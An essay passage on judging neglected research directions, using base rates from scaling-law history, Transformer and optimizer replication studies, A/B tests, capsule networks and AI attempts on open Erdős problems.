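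A newcomer in 1998 would probably have gained less than the happy ending suggests. A doctoral student who started then would have finished in about 2003, nine years before AlexNet, and would have been looking for work in a field with few jobs. Suppose she thought there was an even chance that neural networks were right and, if they were, a 5% chance each year that they would start to work well. The probability that they would do so within *n* years is

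0.5 × (1 − 0.95ⁿ)

This is 11% over a five-year doctorate, 26% over the fourteen years it took, and 44% over a forty-year career. A tenured professor could reasonably take that bet, while a student who agreed with him about everything might reasonably refuse it. If many of the people who examine a direction are students or have short contracts, their decisions are mostly evidence about whether it will produce results soon.

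Some of Hinton's students did extraordinarily well, but we hear about them because they were there when neural networks began to work. Sutskever arrived several years after 1998, and the lab had only about ten places. Many people who had spent those years on SVMs switched after 2012, although by then others had taken the credit for the breakthrough.

By the mid-2000s at least, someone who mainly wanted to speed up progress would have done better to collect data than to design another network. The field already had most of the algorithms it needed but lacked the data. Fei-Fei Li's idea of collecting far more data was unpopular too, and AlexNet's success showed its value three years after she released ImageNet.

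## Scaling language models before GPT-3

In the 1990s, neural networks needed faster computers and more data than were available. By 2019 several large companies had plenty of both, but a smaller AI company, OpenAI, got ahead of them with language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict the next piece of a text and write by making one such prediction after another. In May 2020 OpenAI described GPT-3, a language model more than a hundred times the size of its predecessor, GPT-2, but otherwise much like it. Google had far more money and computers than OpenAI, and its researchers had invented the transformer, the network design that both models use.

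OpenAI was betting on the scaling hypothesis. Gwern's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, written mostly in the months after GPT-3 appeared, gives a strong version: once researchers have a design that works at any size, they can simply train larger and larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge by itself. A model can predict a lot of text just by learning spelling and common phrases. But to predict whether ice cream in a freezer will "melt" or "freeze", it needs something like knowledge of the world. Such cases are rare, so a small improvement in average prediction could reflect a large gain in ability.

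### The power law

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how prediction improves with size. They worked at OpenAI and trained transformers with anything from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. They then calculated each model's loss, which is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token (a word or part of a word) that actually came next. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. As long as a model had enough data and training time, its loss depended on its number of parameters, *N*, as follows:

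L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

Doubling the number of parameters, *N*, multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or about 0.95, so the loss falls by about 5% whatever the starting size. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the formula gives a loss of 2.30, which means the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 10%. With 3 billion parameters, the loss is 2.19 and the probability is 11%. With 175 billion, the size of GPT-3, they would be 1.60 and 20%.

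Kaplan and colleagues found similar laws for data and computing power. The returns diminish steeply. Halving the loss takes about 9,000 times as many parameters or, even when used optimally, a million times as much computing power. The network's shape hardly mattered. A network with six wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

### Who knew what, and when

Researchers at the Chinese company Baidu had found power laws two years earlier. Hestness, Narang and colleagues used about fifty years' worth of GPU time to test how error falls with more training data in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition (*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, 2017). Error followed a power law in all four. Better network designs lowered the whole curve but didn't make it steeper.

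Hestness and colleagues concluded that more data and larger models were likely to improve accuracy predictably, and remarked that most people already believed they would help. But in their tests of word prediction, the exponent relating loss to data was only 0.066, so halving the loss would take nearly 40,000 times as much data. A reader could have taken the paper as a reason to scale up language models or as evidence that doing so would cost too much.

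*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), which introduced GPT-3, lists the sizes of most earlier models. The table adds Meena, a Google chatbot.

| Date | Model | Organisation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | GPT | OpenAI | 0.1 billion |
| October 2018 | BERT | Google | 0.3 billion |
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | OpenAI | 1.5 billion |
| September 2019 | Megatron-LM | Nvidia | 8 billion |
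| October 2019 | T5 | Google | 11 billion |
| January 2020 | Meena | Google | 2.6 billion |
| February 2020 | Turing-NLG | Microsoft | 17 billion |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion |

Researchers were already scaling up language models before GPT-3. The largest published model grew 170-fold in the preceding twenty months, and Google, Nvidia and Microsoft all took part. But only OpenAI tried a tenfold jump in a single step.

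The results published by then gave only modest encouragement. GPT-2 could attempt tasks that nobody had trained it for, but usually did them badly. It got 4% right on one standard set of questions and scored 55 points on another test, CoQA, more than 35 behind the best specialised system. Brown and colleagues wrote that it was "plausible" that a larger model would be much better at picking up a task from a few examples in its prompt. GPT-3 was much better, scoring 85 on CoQA. It also got 71% of a set of trivia questions right, more than models specially trained to answer such questions from memory. It still did poorly on some other tests, including several of reading comprehension.

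Gwern estimates that training GPT-3 cost about $5 million at list prices for computing. The whole project cost more, because that figure excludes salaries and earlier experiments. CIFAR had set aside twice that figure for ten years of its neural networks programme.

### Why richer organisations did not go first

Other companies had less time to act on the evidence than the dates suggest. Baidu's results came out in 2017, but OpenAI's paper with much more thorough measurements appeared in January 2020, only four months before GPT-3. All ten people who wrote it also worked on the GPT-3 paper, so OpenAI could plan the model using results its rivals hadn't seen. One of the ten, Dario Amodei, had also led a speech-recognition project at Baidu in which Hestness and colleagues saw an early example of a power law. It is therefore not very surprising that no other company went first, though it is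 more surprising that they took so long to follow.

Cost kept universities out, since few academic groups could spend $5 million on a single experiment, but it can't explain what the large companies did. By OpenAI's estimates, GPT-3 took only about twice as much computing power as AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned to play the board game Go. DeepMind, an AI company with the same parent as Google, built AlphaGo Zero in 2017.

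Researchers also had reasons to prefer inventing new methods. Hestness and colleagues noted that the search for better network designs produces insights and publications, although progress depends on "unreliable epiphany", and they recommended scaling as a lower-risk complement. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey in which 62% of industry respondents described their jobs as publication-oriented. This helps explain why a company with enough computers might still have few people who wanted to use them all on a larger copy of an old model.

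Gwern's main explanation is that the other companies didn't believe in the scaling hypothesis. He thought DeepMind held a weaker version, in which large models matter but researchers must first discover the right algorithm for each part of the mind. He considered Google Brain, Google's own AI lab, too practical to spend so much on a speculative idea. But Gwern was judging these companies from outside, by their published work and researchers' tweets, so he could only guess at their motives.

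People at OpenAI tell a similar story. Sutskever, by then a leading researcher there, said the ideas already existed, but researchers had lacked data, computing power and finally "conviction" that the combination would work. His colleague Wojciech Zaremba recalls people saying that existing methods had no chance of mastering the video game Dota 2. OpenAI was surprised to find that those methods worked extremely well at a large enough scale. If his memory is right, OpenAI had private evidence for scaling from a problem other than language modeling. But people whose gamble paid off are likely to remember their conviction better than their doubts.

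Large firms may also have been cautious because they had more to lose. Gwern points out that DeepMind had secure funding and a long-term plan, while OpenAI could never have beaten DeepMind at DeepMind's own approach. OpenAI was much like the researcher in the earlier example who leaves the crowded approach.

Much of Gwern's scorn for the experts is hindsight. He admits that before GPT-3 he thought the results from Meena, T5 and Turing-NLG showed that the returns from scaling were starting to diminish, and that he expected OpenAI to build a smaller model. He also knows of nobody who made quantitative predictions of what GPT-3 would be able to do.

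### How long the lead lasted

On 26 October 2020, five months after GPT-3, Gwern could find no rival dense model larger than Turing-NLG. Dense models use all their parameters on every token, so his comparison excluded the very large models Google had been building, which use only a fraction of their parameters at a time. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report*, published in March 2021, still called GPT-3 the largest known dense language model.

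The first dense models similar in size to GPT-3 came in 2021. Huawei researchers described PanGu-α, a Chinese-language model with 200 billion parameters, in April, and the South Korean company Naver announced HyperCLOVA, with 204 billion, in May. The Israeli start-up AI21 Labs released the mainly English Jurassic-1, with 178 billion, in August, and DeepMind published Gopher, with 280 billion, in December. OpenAI was therefore about eleven months ahead of Huawei and eighteen ahead of DeepMind. The true gaps may have been shorter, because companies sometimes finish a model long before they describe it.

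If the largest models had kept growing as fast as they did between June 2018 and February 2020, one would have reached GPT-3's size around November 2020. OpenAI got there six months before that date, and nobody else did until five months after it, even though GPT-3 had already shown that it could be done. This is some support for Gwern's view that the others didn't believe in scaling. Gwern recalls in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that the GPT-3 paper met with "no fanfare and much scoffing".

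But a model as large as GPT-3 is also hard to build. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a report on a workshop about GPT-3, mentions a participant who compared the work to a large particle accelerator experiment because both need many people with different skills. In 2020 Gwern thought GPT-3 was unlikely to start an arms race, but in a note added to his essay in 2025 he concedes that roughly the race he had imagined did follow.

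### What language researchers believed about one another

Michael and colleagues surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of software that handles human language, in May and June 2022. Respondents gave their own opinions and guessed how many of their colleagues agreed. The results cover 327 people with at least two recent papers in the field's main publications, about 5% of all such researchers.

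One statement in the survey, a strong form of the scaling hypothesis, was that existing techniques, scaled up with the data and computing power that could exist this century, would be enough to solve practically any important problem in NLP. Respondents guessed on average that 47% of their colleagues would agree, but only 17% did, which was the largest error in the survey. They also guessed that 58% would say the field focused too much on scale, and 72% did.

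These answers don't show what people believed in 2019. Not everyone who rejected the strong statement thought scaling was useless, since 57% regarded recent work on large models as a significant step towards artificial general intelligence. The sample was mostly academic, and more than a third had heard about the survey on Twitter.

Researchers misjudged opinion in their own field by thirty percentage points, and those who were completely confident in their guesses did slightly worse than the rest. A claim that everyone in a field has considered and rejected an idea is the same kind of guess. Unless the person making it can name those who rejected the idea and their reasons, it shouldn't count as evidence that many people have seriously examined the idea.

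Such mistakes can also keep researchers out of a direction, even if most people in the field value it. Michael and colleagues warn that young researchers may avoid a topic they think is important because they believe others don't value it. In the survey, 82% of respondents wanted NLP to make more use of fields such as linguistics and cognitive science, but on average they guessed that only 53% did. Michael and colleagues suggested that so little of this work was happening, despite the support for it, because few researchers knew how to get useful results from it.

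### A gamble worth taking

In early 2020, there were good reasons to doubt that GPT-3 would work. It was more than a hundred times larger than any model Kaplan and colleagues had tested. Their equations contradicted one another at around a trillion parameters, so they expected the trend to break down at or before that size. They warned that this estimate could be off by a factor of ten in either direction, so the trend might fail before reaching GPT-3's size. They also didn't know whether a lower loss would make models better at useful tasks.

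*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) got at least one important detail wrong. It concluded that with ten times as much computing power, developers should make a model about five times larger and use only twice as much data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, credits this advice with leading to large models such as GPT-3. In 2022, DeepMind researchers found that model size and data should instead grow at about the same rate, which meant that GPT-3 had succeeded despite being far too large for the amount of text it learned from.

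A $5 million training run with a 20% chance of success is worth trying if success would be worth more than $25 million. If the whole project costs ten times as much as the training run, success has to be worth more than $250 million, which was still a reasonable hope for a company the size of Google. So uncertainty about whether scaling would work doesn't explain why only one company tried such a large jump.

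Researchers could soon predict the loss itself fairly reliably. *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI fitted a scaling law to smaller models, some of which used 10,000 times less computing power than GPT-4. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI used the law to predict its final loss very accurately.

People still disagree about how much a lower loss matters. *larger language models may disappoint you*, a sceptical post on LessWrong, accepted that larger models would be useful but predicted that they wouldn't be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not, and that they would remain weak at abstract reasoning. This prediction was wrong about what language models would be able to do by 2026. But besides making models larger, developers have trained them with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, and let them reason at length before replying. The progress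 since GPT-3 therefore doesn't show whether scale alone would have been enough.

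## How often plausible new ideas work

GPT-3 and neural networks both succeeded against long odds. People remember them because they succeeded, so a newcomer can't learn from them how many equally promising ideas failed. For that she needs a base rate, the share of all comparable ideas tried that succeeded. The figure of one good direction in ten used in the earlier examples was an assumption. Researchers in a few fields have counts that include the failures, which give some idea of whether that figure is reasonable.

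### Fifty-one variants of the Transformer

In the three years after the Transformer appeared, researchers proposed many changes to it, usually with experiments that showed an improvement. Yet most people who trained Transformers stayed close to the original design. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang, Chung and colleagues, 2021) investigates why.

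The researchers rebuilt each variant in the same software and compared it with a standard Transformer of 223 million parameters. With a few exceptions, each variant had about the same number of parameters as the standard model or used about the same amount of computation. The researchers trained all the models on the same web text, nearly all with the same settings. They then trained each one further on language understanding, summarising and answering questions, and separately trained it to translate English into German. They also repeated the first eighth of the main training run five times per variant to measure how much the results varied by chance.

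Of the 51 variants in the results, 15 finished with a lower loss than the standard model. Five of these beat it by 0.011 or less, a small margin given that repeated runs of the standard model had a standard deviation of 0.005. Another four needed more parameters or ran more slowly. The remaining six, 12% of the total, were clear improvements without either drawback. Five of the six are versions of one idea, the gated linear unit, which computes two transformations of its input and multiplies them together, so that one controls how much of the other gets through. The sixth simplifies the step that keeps the numbers inside the network at a steady scale.

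This count is a little harsh, because some of the variants were designed for other purposes. One reused the same weights in every layer, which cut the parameters from 223 million to 65 million, and another used about a sixth of the computation. You wouldn't expect either to lower the loss.

Narang and colleagues considered several reasons why the other changes had looked better when their inventors tested them. They might have rebuilt some of them incorrectly, so they wrote to the inventors of 12 techniques. Six replied, and all six confirmed that the new version was correct. Poor settings might also have hurt some variants' results, so they tried 25 configurations of the Universal Transformer, which had performed disappointingly. Only two improved on its first result, and neither matched the standard model. They concluded that many improvements probably depend on the software and tasks their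 inventors used. Several of the changes that did help came from the software the researchers used for the comparison. This fits their explanation, but it also suggests that the comparison favoured those changes.

Practitioners had ignored most of these changes, and this evidence suggests they were right to. They did adopt the good ones, and by 2026 gated units and the simpler scaling step were both part of the standard design for language models. Anyone who trains a model benefits directly from a change that works and can often try it without permission, so good ideas are less likely to stay neglected here than in most research.

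### Newer changes and faster training

*Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with 19 changes proposed between 2020 and 2026. The researchers trained models with 1.2 billion parameters and scored them on 12 standard tests. Six changes seemed to help, six seemed to hurt, and seven made no clear difference.

If you test 19 useless changes at the 5% significance level, you have a 62% chance of at least one false success. After Zhao and colleagues corrected for this, two of the six improvements remained. When they tried both in a model with 3 billion parameters, one made training break down in all three attempts, so by the strictest count one of the 19 changes worked.

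That is probably too strict. At the larger size, all seven promising changes that finished training beat the standard model, by 0.9 to 1.7 percentage points. Two of them had shown no clear benefit before. But the researchers trained the standard model only once at that size, so an unlucky run would have made all seven look good.

In the re-test, one new version of attention, the part of a Transformer that relates words to one another, raised the loss by only 2.4% but lowered the average test score by 16 points. Someone who ran a quick experiment and measured only the loss would have thought it almost as good as the standard version.

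A comparison of optimizers gives a different reason for inflated claims. An optimizer is the rule for adjusting a network's weights at each step of training. Most language model developers use AdamW, although the inventors of rival optimizers have often claimed that theirs train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tested ten rivals against AdamW in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*. They tuned each optimizer separately, changing one setting at a time until no change helped, and compared how much text each needed to reach the same loss.

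The best speedup over AdamW was 1.4 times, on the smallest models. On models with 1.2 billion parameters it was about 1.1 times, and these models did no better on other tests than models trained with AdamW. Many of the claims of larger speedups came from comparisons with a badly tuned AdamW. Several papers had borrowed their settings from GPT-3, and Wen and colleagues found that changing just one of these, the learning rate (the size of each adjustment), could make AdamW twice as fast. A well-tuned new optimizer could therefore appear to double the speed of training without being any better than AdamW.

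Several of these optimizers did beat AdamW, but only slightly. Their inventors had mainly overestimated how much they helped, which matters for anyone who justifies pursuing an idea that is unlikely to work by the size of its payoff.

### Ideas that companies had already approved

Software companies have the largest counts of how often plausible new ideas work. In an A/B test, a company shows some randomly chosen users a new version of a page and the rest the old one, then compares how the two groups behave. Large companies run thousands of these tests a year and record the failures as well as the successes.

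Kohavi and Dmitriev (2016) report that about a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft improved the measure they were meant to improve, a third made no detectable difference, and a third made it worse. In 2013, the team behind Bing, Microsoft's search engine, reported a lower success rate for its ideas, since years of testing had already improved the product. Across the companies covered by *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022), success rates range from about 8% to 33%, with a median of 10%.

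These ideas had already survived a good deal of scrutiny. *Online Experimentation at Microsoft* (Kohavi, Crook and colleagues, 2009) describes ideas that passed every internal evaluation, went through development, and then failed. It also reports a contest in which 21 people guessed which of six designs for a property-search box would do best in a test. Three were right, and random guessing would have given three or four correct answers.

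### Scoring research ideas before and after

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) compared expert ratings of research ideas before and after the ideas were carried out. It covered 43 ideas for new ways of prompting language models, 19 from human experts and 24 from an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now well out of date. Expert reviewers first scored the written proposals. Si and colleagues then randomly assigned each idea to a researcher, who spent about 100 hours carrying it out and wrote a short paper. Other experts scored the results without knowing where the ideas had come from.

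| Average score out of 10 | Proposal | Finished project |
|---|---|---|
| Human ideas, overall | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| AI ideas, overall | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| Human ideas, effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| AI ideas, effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 |

On the reviewers' scale, an overall score of 4 means "Ok but not good enough" for a major conference. An effectiveness score of 3 means the idea worked about as well as existing methods, and a 5 means results were mixed. The average idea produced little or no improvement, regardless of who proposed it.

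The reviewers were also poor at predicting which proposals would turn out well. The correlation between an idea's overall scores before and after it was carried out was 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for AI ideas, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is none. With so few projects, these figures are imprecise, and a correlation of 0.5 for the human ideas would still be consistent with the data. All the ideas were small enough to finish in three months, and larger projects might be easier to judge.

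If experts are this poor at judging ideas in advance, an absence of researchers is only weak evidence against a direction. But a newcomer who thinks her own idea is excellent is also judging in advance, so her enthusiasm is weak evidence too. She therefore has to rely on the base rate at which plausible new ideas work.

### The case from base rates

Here are the counts together.

| Ideas | Standard of success | Share that succeeded |
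|---|---|---|
| 51 Transformer variants, 2021 | Any reduction in loss | 29% |
| 51 Transformer variants, 2021 | Clear reduction at no extra cost | 12% |
| 19 Transformer changes, 2026 | Apparent improvement | 32% |
| 19 Transformer changes, 2026 | Survived correction and a larger model | 5% |
| Product changes at Microsoft | Improved the intended measure | About 33% |
| Product changes, median success rate | Improved the intended measure | 10% |

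This argument against an unworked direction doesn't depend on how good the experts are. Most plausible ideas fail, so the direction will probably fail too, even if nobody has ever examined it. An untested idea should presumably do worse than the ideas in the table, because somebody had already worked out most of the details of each of those and had either published an experiment in its favour or persuaded a company to build it.

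One good reply is that these ideas all had to improve something many people had already improved, which is hard. Bing's success rate was below Microsoft's overall rate for this reason. The first person to work on a neglected problem may find much easier gains. Nobody has a good count of how often that happens, although the contests for alignment ideas discussed later come closer to one.

The other reply is that a direction contains many ideas. If each has an independent 10% chance of working, a researcher who tries ten has a 65% chance of at least one success. But ideas within a direction tend to share assumptions, and if a shared assumption is wrong, they may all fail. The chance that a direction produces something useful is therefore probably higher than 10% but well below 65%.

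So 10% was a defensible starting point for the earlier examples, as would be any figure from 5% to 30%, depending on what counts as good.

### Hinton's other idea

Having been right before may not be enough reason to make an exception for someone's new idea. Geoffrey Hinton was right about neural networks, but he also thought that convolutional networks, which he used in his 2012 success, were a poor way to recognise objects, and he spent years on an alternative, the capsule network.

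A capsule is a unit in a neural network that outputs several numbers, where an ordinary unit outputs one. These numbers can describe whether something is present and how it is positioned. One capsule might detect a nose and another a mouth, and each predicts where the whole face should be. If the predictions agree, the network passes them on to a capsule for faces. If they don't, the nose and mouth probably belong to different things. Hinton hoped that such a network would break an object into parts, as people seem to, and so recognise it from unfamiliar angles.

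*An Algorithm for Routing Capsules in All Domains* (2019) recounts that early capsule networks did better than convolutional networks at separating overlapping digits, and coped well with objects in new positions. But in *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* (2023), Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues report that nobody had yet made Hinton's design work on datasets of a reasonable size, despite major efforts. They argue that this is probably impossible, because the networks don't learn to break objects into parts.

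*Vanishing Activations* (2023) accepts that capsule networks have not scaled, but notes that they still lead on small tests of unfamiliar viewpoints and suggests that they might become competitive if researchers can keep more of the capsules active. In these respects, and in their trouble with today's chips, capsule networks seem rather like neural networks in 1998. However, Simard and colleagues' networks kept improving as the training data grew, whereas capsule networks stop improving and eventually get worse as researchers add layers. Capsule networks may still turn out to be a good idea that came too early, but they have not displaced the standard designs.

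Hinton's success with neural networks was a good reason to take capsules seriously in 2017, but not to expect them to work. Even two successes can be luck. If a thousand researchers each back two long shots, and each long shot independently has a 10% chance of working, about ten researchers will be right both times. They will seem gifted, but if they were only lucky, their third idea has the same 10% chance as anyone else's.

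### The contrarians nobody remembers

People who defend an unpopular idea often cite scientists whom experts once wrongly dismissed, such as Mendel and Hinton. These examples are accurate, but they don't show how likely the next unpopular idea is to be right, because they leave out everyone who was dismissed and wrong. This is survivorship bias, the error of judging a group by the members who are still visible.

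You can't tell from a list of a hundred vindicated contrarians how often contrarians are right. The list could come from 200 contrarians, half of whom were right, or from 100,000, of whom one in a thousand was. You also can't find all the ones who were wrong by searching harder, because few people write biographies of someone who spent thirty years on a theory that failed.

Expert resistance may count against an idea even if, as some people claim, experts resisted most great discoveries at first. Imagine 1,000 new ideas, ten of them great. Experts resist eight of the great ideas and 891 (90%) of the other 990. Only eight of the 899 ideas they resist are great, or 0.9%, which is slightly below the 1% chance that an idea picked at random is great. Resistance counts against an idea if experts resist great ideas less often than bad ones, and you can't learn that from a list of great ideas alone.

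People can just as easily make the reverse mistake of concluding from a list of cranks that contrarians are usually wrong, without counting the contrarians who were right.

### Believing it will fail and trying it anyway

As with the $600 of light bulbs, an idea that will probably fail can still be worth trying. A direction with a 2% chance of a gain of 100 has an expected gain (the probability times the size of the gain) of 2, while one with a 50% chance of a gain of 1 has an expected gain of 0.5. If both require the same resources, the first is four times as good, even though you should be 98% sure it will fail.

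The long shot is the better choice only if its gain is more than 25, because 2% of 25 is 0.5, the expected gain of the other option. The estimate of 100 can therefore be almost four times too high without changing which option is better. If the probability is also too high, the two errors multiply, so the options are equal if both estimates are twice their true values.

A fourfold error is quite possible. The inventors of several optimizers claimed to double the speed of training, a gain of 100%, but the best gain that careful testing found was 40% on small models and about 10% on larger ones. Their claims were between two and a half and ten times too high. An overestimate of two and a half times would still leave the long shot ahead, with an expected gain of 0.8, but a tenfold overestimate would reduce that gain to 0.2. The inventors had also run experiments, whereas somebody estimating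 the payoff of an untried direction has only an argument to go on. That person is also more likely to pursue the direction if the estimate is too high, a problem known as the winner's curse.

Estimates of the gain are also too high if they ignore what would have happened anyway. If somebody else would have made the same discovery two years later, the gain is only having it two years sooner.

The absence of other researchers matters here because it can lower the probability that a direction is good. In the opening example, that probability fell to 0.5% after ten researchers independently looked at the direction and none took it up. At 0.5%, a gain of 100 has exactly the same expected value as the safe choice, so if the gain is exaggerated at all, the direction is worth less than the safe choice.

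Groups can take long shots more comfortably than individuals can. If fifty researchers each pursue a different idea with an independent 2% chance of success, there is a 64% chance that at least one succeeds, but each researcher still has a 98% chance of failing.

A low success rate also matters less when ideas can be tested quickly. *Online Controlled Experiments at Large Scale* (Kohavi, Deng et al., 2013) reports that Bing ran more than 200 experiments at a time, and credits them with adding hundreds of millions of dollars to its annual revenue, although most of the ideas failed. One change that nobody had valued highly raised revenue by 12%. A researcher who can test an idea in a week can try dozens and keep the one that works. If each test takes three years, she might manage ten in a career, and with a 2% chance of success for each, there is an 82% chance that all ten fail.

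## Open Erdős problems that turned out to be easy

A mathematician can spend months on one open problem, so nobody used to attempt hundreds of neglected ones just to learn how many were easy. An AI system can now attempt that many in a week, which is a fairly direct way to test whether problems stay unsolved because they are hard or because nobody has tried them.

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed hundreds of problems in papers and letters, often with a cash prize of $10 to several thousand dollars. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes how the English mathematician Thomas Bloom began to collect them in a database in early 2023, because he found it hard to keep track of which ones people had solved and which they had forgotten. He wondered whether modern techniques could solve many of the obscure problems and leave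 a core of difficult ones.

### What "open" meant

In Bloom's database, "open" meant roughly that at least one professional mathematician had searched the internet for a published solution and failed to find one, not that anyone had tried to solve the problem. Experts had failed for decades to solve some open problems, but perhaps no one had looked seriously at others.

As with research directions, several failed attempts at a problem are evidence that it is hard, but a lack of attempts is not. The database labeled both kinds of problem "open".

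The "open" label was also often out of date. Between January 2024 and August 2025, 111 problems moved from "open" to "solved", in some cases because somebody found or checked a proof that was years old. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had found published solutions to ten more.

### Seven hundred problems in a week

*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team led by Google DeepMind tried all 700 Erdős problems still open in December 2025. Their system, Aletheia, writes a solution in ordinary mathematical language and then checks it. Mathematicians graded the solutions that passed.

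| Stage | Problems |
|---|---|
| Marked open in the database | 700 |
| Aletheia judged its answer potentially correct | 212 |
| Mathematicians could give a definite grade | 200 |
| The answer was technically correct | 63 |
| The answer addressed the intended question | 13 |
| The solution appears to be new | 4 |

Most of the answers Aletheia approved were wrong. Another 50 were valid but answered a question Erdős had not meant to ask, often a trivial one. Sometimes the database or Erdős himself had left out a condition that makes the problem hard. More often, a technical term had two accepted meanings and Aletheia chose the wrong one.

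Of the 13 answers that counted, nine repeated earlier work. In five cases, Aletheia had found the published solution. In the other four, it seems to have worked out its own solution, and people later found that someone had already solved the problem. The team at one point counted nine new solutions, but the number kept falling as they and outside experts searched further for earlier ones. This search took longer than any other part of the project.

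### Forgotten by everyone, including Erdős

Feng and colleagues say these 13 problems stayed open because they were obscure, not because they were difficult. The earlier solutions are good evidence for this. A 1981 paper had settled problem 1089 in a passing remark, apparently without its authors realising that Erdős had asked the question. Problem 397 was a variant of a question from a 2012 contest to select China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. Marshall Hall had published a counterexample to problem 707 decades before Erdős posed it.

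Erdős had answered problem 333 in a 1977 paper. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and his friend Liam Price did not know this when they announced on Christmas morning in 2025 that GPT-5.2 had solved the problem. Another user of Bloom's website pointed out the paper a few hours later.

Barreto and Price were more successful in January with problem 728. Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, who has followed these efforts closely, judged that AI had solved it more or less autonomously and that nobody had published the result before. He noted that similar results by similar methods did exist. Price had left college without finishing. According to Quanta Magazine, Bloom was surprised that most of the new solutions in early 2026 came from hobbyists and undergraduates using public models. If people with so little training could get these problems solved, the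 problems had stayed open mainly because nobody had been willing to spend an evening on them.

Barreto and Price also noticed that GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it that nobody knew the answer. They got further by presenting the problem as easier than it was. People who assume that an open problem must be hard may similarly give up early.

But the explanation covers only the 13 problems that Aletheia answered. If a system can solve only easy problems, every problem it solves will be easy, whatever the rest of the list is like. The other 687 could be difficult, obscure or both. Language models could solve at least a few of them. Feng and colleagues list six that other models had solved by early February 2026 and Aletheia had not, though one of those also turned out to have an earlier solution.

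### What the finds were worth

This gives some support to the suspicion that researchers overlook easy opportunities, because easy problems had stayed open in a subject full of clever people who enjoy solving them. Feng and colleagues thought the right expert could easily have answered any of these questions, with one possible exception, but experts have limited time.

The finds were rare, however. The 13 meaningful answers came from 1.9% of the list, and the four new ones from 0.6%. Two of those four settled only part of a multi-part problem, and a third followed immediately from published results. The team judged that none of the four deserved a research paper by itself and that some were at the level of student exercises. The best, problem 1051, was "slightly non-trivial", and a group of mathematicians working with AI later extended it into a paper. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the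 University of Toronto, says in Epoch AI's *Daniel Litt AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time* that the early open problems AI solved were at about the level of a middling or easier Olympiad problem.

A second DeepMind team got similar results in May 2026, announcing that its system had resolved 9 of 353 open problems at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the 353 were formal statements, some of which were variants or parts of the same problem. They found that the nine successes concerned seven problems, of which the system had unambiguously resolved four.

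The easy problems probably stayed open because they were minor. Mathematicians are drawn to problems that look important, just as structural biologists crowded onto the most promising proteins, so an easy, important problem seldom stays open for long. Feng and colleagues suspect that people found even the four apparently new solutions years ago but didn't think them important enough to publish.

Somebody may therefore have already done the work in a research direction that looks empty, as with the light rooms for winter depression. The earlier work can be hard to find, for example when it appears only as a remark in a paper about something else, but a week of searching may save a year of repeating it.

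### Sixty-eight problems that people had studied

Tao, interviewed by Wong in *The Edge of Mathematics*, divided the Erdős problems into a small core of high-profile ones that mathematicians really want to solve and a long tail of very obscure ones. Aletheia's successes came from the tail. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, wanted to test AI on the core, so it asked Bloom to choose the most interesting and difficult of the 652 problems still open in August 2026. He chose 68 conjectures, each of which would merit a paper in a high-level journal if solved. Mathematicians had studied most of them heavily for decades.

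Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI models one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. The models had to write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two within the budget and one more for $405. The other four models solved none.

Those zeros are weaker evidence of difficulty than they seem. Aletheia found new solutions to only four of its 700 problems, and at that rate a set of 68 would produce none about two-thirds of the time. The newer models should have been stronger than Aletheia, but they also had to write everything in Lean. A proper comparison would run the same system under the same rules on both sets, and nobody has done this.

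Other figures suggest that AI systems had solved far fewer problems in the core. Scientific American reports that AI tools had helped move about 100 problems to "solved" since October 2025, mostly by finding old solutions. In Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Bloom roughly estimates that by August 2026 AI had solved only three to five problems as significant and difficult as the 68. Epoch AI also made many further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets. These cost more than $220,000 in total and brought the number of solved conjectures to five. It made 172 attempts on 56 of the others and solved none.

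### When the core began to fall

Later results make it harder to say that only neglected problems are easy. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 open problems from across mathematics and published results on 372 of them. OpenAI claimed to have fully solved 63% of the 372, which would be about 6% of the problems the model tried. Only 42% of the 372 came with a complete proof in Lean. Nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems, and OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, advises people to treat claims that one agent solved a problem from one prompt as unverified until others can use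 the model.

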